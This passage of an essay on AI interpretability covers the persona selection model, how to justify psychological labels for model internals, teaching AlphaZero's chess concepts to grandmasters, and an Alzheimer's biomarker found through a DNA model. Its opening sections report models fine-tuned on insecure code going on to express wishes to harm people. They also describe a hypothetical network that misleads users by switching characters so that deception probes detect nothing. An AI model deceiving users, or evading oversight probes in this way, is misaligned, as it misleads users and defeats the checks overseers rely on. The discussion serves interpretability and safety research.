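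This view helps explain some surprising effects of training. Models trained to write insecure code in response to simple requests later expressed a wish to harm people. The code contains nothing about harming people, but someone who secretly writes insecure code is more likely to be malicious in other ways. When users in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code, the wider misbehaviour does not appear, because writing the code is then merely obedient. The code is the same in both cases, so it would be hard to explain the difference without considering what the code implies about its writer. Other researchers had already published these results, however, so the view explains them after the fact.

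If the view is right, human labels should often fit the Assistant's internal states. The network would represent the Assistant's deception much as it represents deception by characters in a novel, so researchers could use existing text to find that representation. Marks and colleagues say that Anthropic's pre-release audits already use probes for deception and awareness of being tested, as a system card for Claude 4.5 describes. But they warn of a streetlight effect, in which researchers may mostly find representations that come from human text because those may be the easiest to interpret.

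The Persona Selection Model is also difficult to refute, because mistakes that a humanlike character wouldn't make can be attributed to the network that plays the character. When a model says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, for example, Marks and colleagues attribute the mistake to the network's limited ability. They are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's traits explain. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message, not reply to it. The message said that a coin flip would decide whether the user posed a dice problem or asked for help poisoning a city's water. The model chose the outcome that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the network usually showed no such preference before it was trained as an assistant. The Assistant's preferences may have carried over into text that isn't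 the Assistant's, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own.

### When the description and the cause differ

Dennett's argument about tacit knowledge implies that a psychological description can predict behaviour without naming any of its causes. His example was a chess program that someone described as thinking it should get its queen out early. The description is useful to an opponent, but the habit results from how the program's rules work together rather than from a rule about the queen.

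Marks and colleagues describe how a network could deceive users without playing a character who lies. Suppose it can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers then train it to answer most questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when someone asks about the Olympics. In the second case neither character lies, so a probe trained on lying characters might find nothing, even though the system as a whole misleads users and can fairly be called deceptive. To fix the problem, developers would have to find whatever makes the network switch.

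### What would justify a psychological word

Researchers have good reason to use a psychological word for an internal structure if the word lets them correctly predict what happens when they intervene on that structure. The predictions should cover a range of situations, including ones the researchers didn't use to choose the word.

Suppose a researcher calls a direction "deception" because it separates true from false statements in role-play. Suppressing it should then make the model more honest in quite different tasks, such as reporting on its own code. It should also reduce misleading omissions, which contain no false statements. The model should still be able to define "deception" and write a story about a liar. If it can no longer do so, the direction may represent the topic of deception instead of an intention to deceive. The words discussed above make similar predictions:

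| Word | Why researchers chose it | What else it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Blissful | The direction came from stories about bliss | It affects behaviour differently from other pleasant emotions |
| Evil | The direction came from contrasting examples of the trait | It increases harmful behaviour of kinds absent from those examples |
| Deceptive intent | "Fake", "trick" and similar words appeared in the lens | Removing them reduces later deception, as well as talk about it |
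| Metacognition | "Damn" appeared when the model was told not to think of something | It appears more often when suppression fails than when it succeeds |

A word may pass some of these tests and fail others. "Workspace" has passed several about reasoning and control, which justifies using it for those functions. Until researchers have tested the other words, they can use narrower descriptions, such as "raises preference scores" instead of "blissful" or "vocabulary of cheating" instead of "deceptive intent".

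## Whether people can learn concepts that only a model had

Words such as "deception" can describe a model only where it resembles people. But people may be able to learn a concept that only a model has, as they learn new concepts from one another. If so, the limits that today's vocabulary places on what researchers can report need not be permanent. The best evidence comes from chess, where researchers tried to teach some of AlphaZero's ideas to four of the world's strongest players.

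### Why researchers looked in a chess program

Chess players have written down their ideas for centuries, so it is fairly clear what people know about the game. Programs have long played it better than any person. AlphaZero learned without human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts correspond strongly to its representations.

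Human concepts may match a chess network's representations less closely in its deeper layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. They describe the deeper representations as alien. The lower accuracy may not mean that the concepts are missing, because a probe can also fail when researchers look for the right information in the wrong form, as happened with Othello-GPT.

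Unlike the two studies above, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) aimed to find a concept that players lacked and teach it to them. It appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

### From preferred moves to concepts

For any position, AlphaZero's search through possible continuations yields one line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. Schut and colleagues assumed that the reason for the preference leaves a trace in the network's activations along the preferred line. They therefore looked for a direction v that satisfies

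v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activation after t moves of the preferred line, z⁻ₜ is the activation after t moves of a rejected line, and the dot product scores an activation against the direction. If a line is meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Among the directions that fit, the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, which keeps most entries at zero.

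Suppose activations had only three numbers, with (2, 5, 1) on the preferred line and (2, 3, 4) on the rejected one. The direction (0, 1, 0) fits because it scores the preferred line higher, at 5 against 3. The direction (0, 0, −1) also fits, at −1 against −4. A second pair of lines, with (1, 4, 6) preferred to (3, 2, 5), rules out the second direction, which scores the preferred line lower, at −6 against −5. The researchers therefore compared each preferred line with several rejected ones that branched off at different moves.

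Nobody told the method which chess concepts to look for. To favour ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in its training, the researchers used positions where two versions of it, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. (A lead of 75 points means scoring about 61% against the weaker version.)

### Testing whether a concept is teachable and new

Many of the resulting directions represented ideas that players already know, or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove them.

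The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another program. Each student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. As a control, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it much less. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, some students reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

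For the second filter, the researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and derived a set of basic directions from each group. They counted a concept as new if the directions from AlphaZero's games always rebuilt it more accurately than the same number of directions from human games. They had some reason to expect a difference, because in one late layer the activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games.

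The test for novelty is less convincing than the test for teachability. It compares a concept with the games people have played, so it may miss ideas that players understand but think too risky to use. Nearly three-quarters of the concepts tested for novelty also passed. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a concept may be closely related to familiar ones and still be new in how it applies to particular positions.

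### Teaching four grandmasters

The four participants were grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with a different set for each player, in three phases:

1. The player tried to solve four puzzles for each concept.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again, this time with AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
3. The player tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts.

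The researchers gave the players no names, definitions or descriptions of the concepts and did not tell them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

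The fourth player's result is slightly uncertain because the journal article reports a gain of 6 percentage points, but its fractions imply 9. The preprint by Schut and colleagues gives a final score of 44%, which would fit 7 out of 16.

Two puzzles for one concept show what the players had to learn. In the first, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero instead moves it to g5, lets a black pawn attack it, and then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance exposes Black's king, which justifies a detour that looks like a waste of time. White can later give up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together, and still have the better position. White would be losing if the pawn had not advanced. In the second puzzle, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster missed both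 ideas and called part of the second plan "not natural". This player solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

It is hard to say what the two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, often by placing the pieces better, but that would also describe a lot of other good chess. They admit that their description may miss much of the concept. They also measured how it relates to concepts that people have already labelled, and found links with gaining space and recapturing material.

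### How much the players learned

All four players improved, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for the average, which looks too small. With that mix of results, a total gain of 11 puzzles implies a standard error of at least 0.3 across the concepts. The improvement probably still isn't just luck, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

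A bigger problem is that the study describes no control group. A player who has just seen a dozen of AlphaZero's strange-looking solutions may start to distrust the natural move, which could raise the score even if the player had learned nothing about a particular concept. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think that players at this level are less prone to it, since they routinely look for unobvious moves. They could have tested this by teaching some players with random positions from AlphaZero's games and comparing the results, as they had done with the student program. With only four players available, they chose to cover more concepts instead, and they call the study a proof of concept.

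The success rate is also weak evidence about machine concepts in general, because the researchers taught only concepts that had passed a strict filter for teachability, and taught them to people with exceptional skill at learning from chess positions. Someone who had just learned the rules might learn nothing from the same examples.

### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease

It is harder to tell whether researchers have learned anything from a model's concepts in medicine than in chess. Chess players can test an idea by playing on, but a pattern that a medical model relies on may reflect a disease or merely how the data was collected.

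Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes one of the clearest attempts to learn a concept from a model. The interpretability company studied Pleiades, a model with 7 billion weights that Prima Mente had trained on human DNA and methylation, the chemical marks attached to DNA. A classifier built on Pleiades can detect Alzheimer's disease from loose fragments of DNA in blood. Goodfire trained an SAE on the model's last layer and found that nine features, all of which tracked fragment length, accounted for most of the classifier's performance. The researchers had expected methylation to be the main signal because earlier research had linked it to the disease.

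The researchers then tested fragment length without the network. They built a simple classifier from 11 measurements of fragment length in particular regions of the genome, using data from 81 people, about half of them with Alzheimer's. They then tried it on 25 people from a different study. A classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, so guessing scores 0.5.

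| Information used | Score on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated types of cell the fragments came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length probably carries some information about the disease in this second group, but the intervals overlap so much that its advantage over methylation is uncertain. The final classifier did no better than guessing on Parkinson's disease data, which suggests that it does not simply detect brain damage of any kind. Goodfire does not know whether fragment length reflects the disease itself or some other difference between the groups. The company reports no confirmation by an outside laboratory, though it says that tests on larger groups are under way. According to the trade publication GEN, Prima Mente is also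 running studies that follow people over time.

If the result holds up, researchers will have learned something useful from the model, but not a new concept. Cancer researchers already use fragment length to look for tumours, and anyone can measure it. Researchers lacked a reason to try it for Alzheimer's until the model pointed to it. The discovery therefore fits the view that existing words are enough.

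Other projects have produced candidate concepts on a larger scale. In *Glyph*, Holland and Kumar (2026) applied SAEs to a model of abdominal scans, radiology reports and laboratory results from 41,628 patients. They identified 397 concepts that help to predict disease, which they offer as hypotheses. Because their system describes each feature as a coded clinical concept, it is better suited to finding new links between familiar concepts than to finding unfamiliar ones. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, a study of small antibody fragments, comes closer to finding something that specialists had not described. Some of its features were associated with particular building blocks that may help these proteins withstand heat, though experts still had to interpret each feature by hand.

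A feature without a known meaning is not necessarily a discovery. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, examined two models trained on gene activity in single cells. Depending on the layer and model, 29% to 59% of the features matched entries in biological databases. The rest could be new biology, flaws in the SAE or patterns that matter only within the model. The models also seemed to have learned which genes tend to be active together but very little about which genes control which. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) makes the general point that interpretability is about "interpreting the *model*, not the *world*", so a researcher can describe a model's concept perfectly and still learn nothing true about biology.

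### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Even a flawless experiment with grandmasters would show only that people can learn some machine concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism makes a broader claim. Its strong form holds that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of any intelligence whose knowledge belongs to a certain "explanatory complexity class", and its weak form holds that they can understand most of it. The principle claims only that people can come to understand a model's concepts, whereas the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that people and models will arrive at the same ones.

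The idea comes largely from the physicist David Deutsch, who argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. In the same way, any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would like a similar theory of understanding, in which any intelligence of a certain class can understand any other in that class.

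No such theory exists yet. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that the principle is true, and they leave it to others to define the class and then prove or refute the claim. The principle is trivially true if the class includes only knowledge that people can understand, but it is a bold claim with little evidence if the class includes everything a future AI system might know. The two authors think a good argument against even the weak form should make interpretability researchers reconsider what they work on.

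The weak form also needs a measure of "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest variance explained, but J-space is a good reason to choose a different measure. J-space holds less than a tenth of the variance, yet Claude relies on it for much of its reasoning.

Recent work on neurons gives some support to the view that people can learn a model's concepts. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which researchers were debating by October 2026, Cammarata proposes that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. One well-known neuron in an early image model responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and researchers had long treated it as a mixture of unrelated things. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata found that the neuron responds to a V shape that both share. This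 way of grouping objects is unfamiliar but easy to explain.

Cammarata calls the proposal a working hypothesis. *Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. These views are closer than they sound, because someone could recognise what every neuron responds to and still not know how billions of them combine to produce an answer.

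### What people can follow in principle but not in practice

The comparison with computers leaves out how long an explanation takes to follow. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any computation, but a language model with 7 billion weights needs roughly 14 billion additions and multiplications to process one token. At one operation per second without a break, this would take more than 440 years, and the person might not understand the result any better.

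Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that people have limited memory, speed and attention, but assume that good explanations, notes and other tools can make up for this. Often these tools can. Mathematicians, for example, follow very long proofs by establishing intermediate results and then relying on them without going through the details again. This works because each intermediate result makes sense on its own.

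A machine concept might not divide up so conveniently. Suppose that 30 yes-or-no properties determine whether it applies, with no pattern in which combinations count. The only full description would be a table with about 1.07 billion rows. Reading it at one row per second would take 34 years, and no one could remember it well enough to use it. Training probably favours more regular concepts, since a network has to apply what it learns to new cases. But a concept regular enough for a network with billions of weights to learn can still be too complicated for a person, who can keep only a few things in mind.

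The time available to understand an explanation depends on its purpose. A scientist can spend a year on one, while a tournament player has a few minutes for a move, and an operator may have even less time to decide whether to stop an AI agent. The same explanation could be enough for the scientist and useless to the other two. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's wording leaves unclear which standard applies, because they describe alien concepts as both "fundamentally" incomprehensible and "effectively" untranslatable. The second sense is the one that matters to anyone making a decision, and only that sense covers a concept that would take four centuries to grasp.

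### Recognising a concept, using it and stating it

Someone who knows a concept may be able to recognise which new cases it covers, use it to make better decisions in those cases, or state it well enough for another person to apply it. People can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, most native English speakers use "a" and "the" correctly but could not state the rules for a learner.

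The AlphaZero study tested only whether players could use the concepts to find moves in new positions. Players never had to say which positions shared a concept, so the study didn't test whether they could recognise one. Researchers could easily add such a test by mixing new positions from two concepts and asking players to sort them. This would also partly compensate for the lack of a control group, since a general willingness to play strange moves would not help players sort positions.

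In the preprint, some grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one, so noticing the right move is not enough to use a concept. The players wrote down their thoughts about individual puzzles, and the researchers tried to describe what the puzzles shared. Nobody tested whether the players' comments or the researchers' descriptions could teach the concept to another player.

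The Alzheimer's study, by contrast, has a finding that is easy to state and to check. Unusually short DNA fragments from certain regions may be a sign of the disease, and a laboratory can easily look for them in a blood sample. But nobody knows how well this test would work for new patients in a clinic.

A concept that people can use but not state is difficult to report. Schut and colleagues published the chess positions they used, which are probably the most accurate record of what they taught, and other strong players can study them. A name for the concept would make the positions easier to discuss but, like the neologisms that researchers have trained into models, would not provide a definition. However, a doctor who has to justify a diagnosis, or a company that has to explain a refusal, could not rely on the other person to work out the concept from a set of examples.
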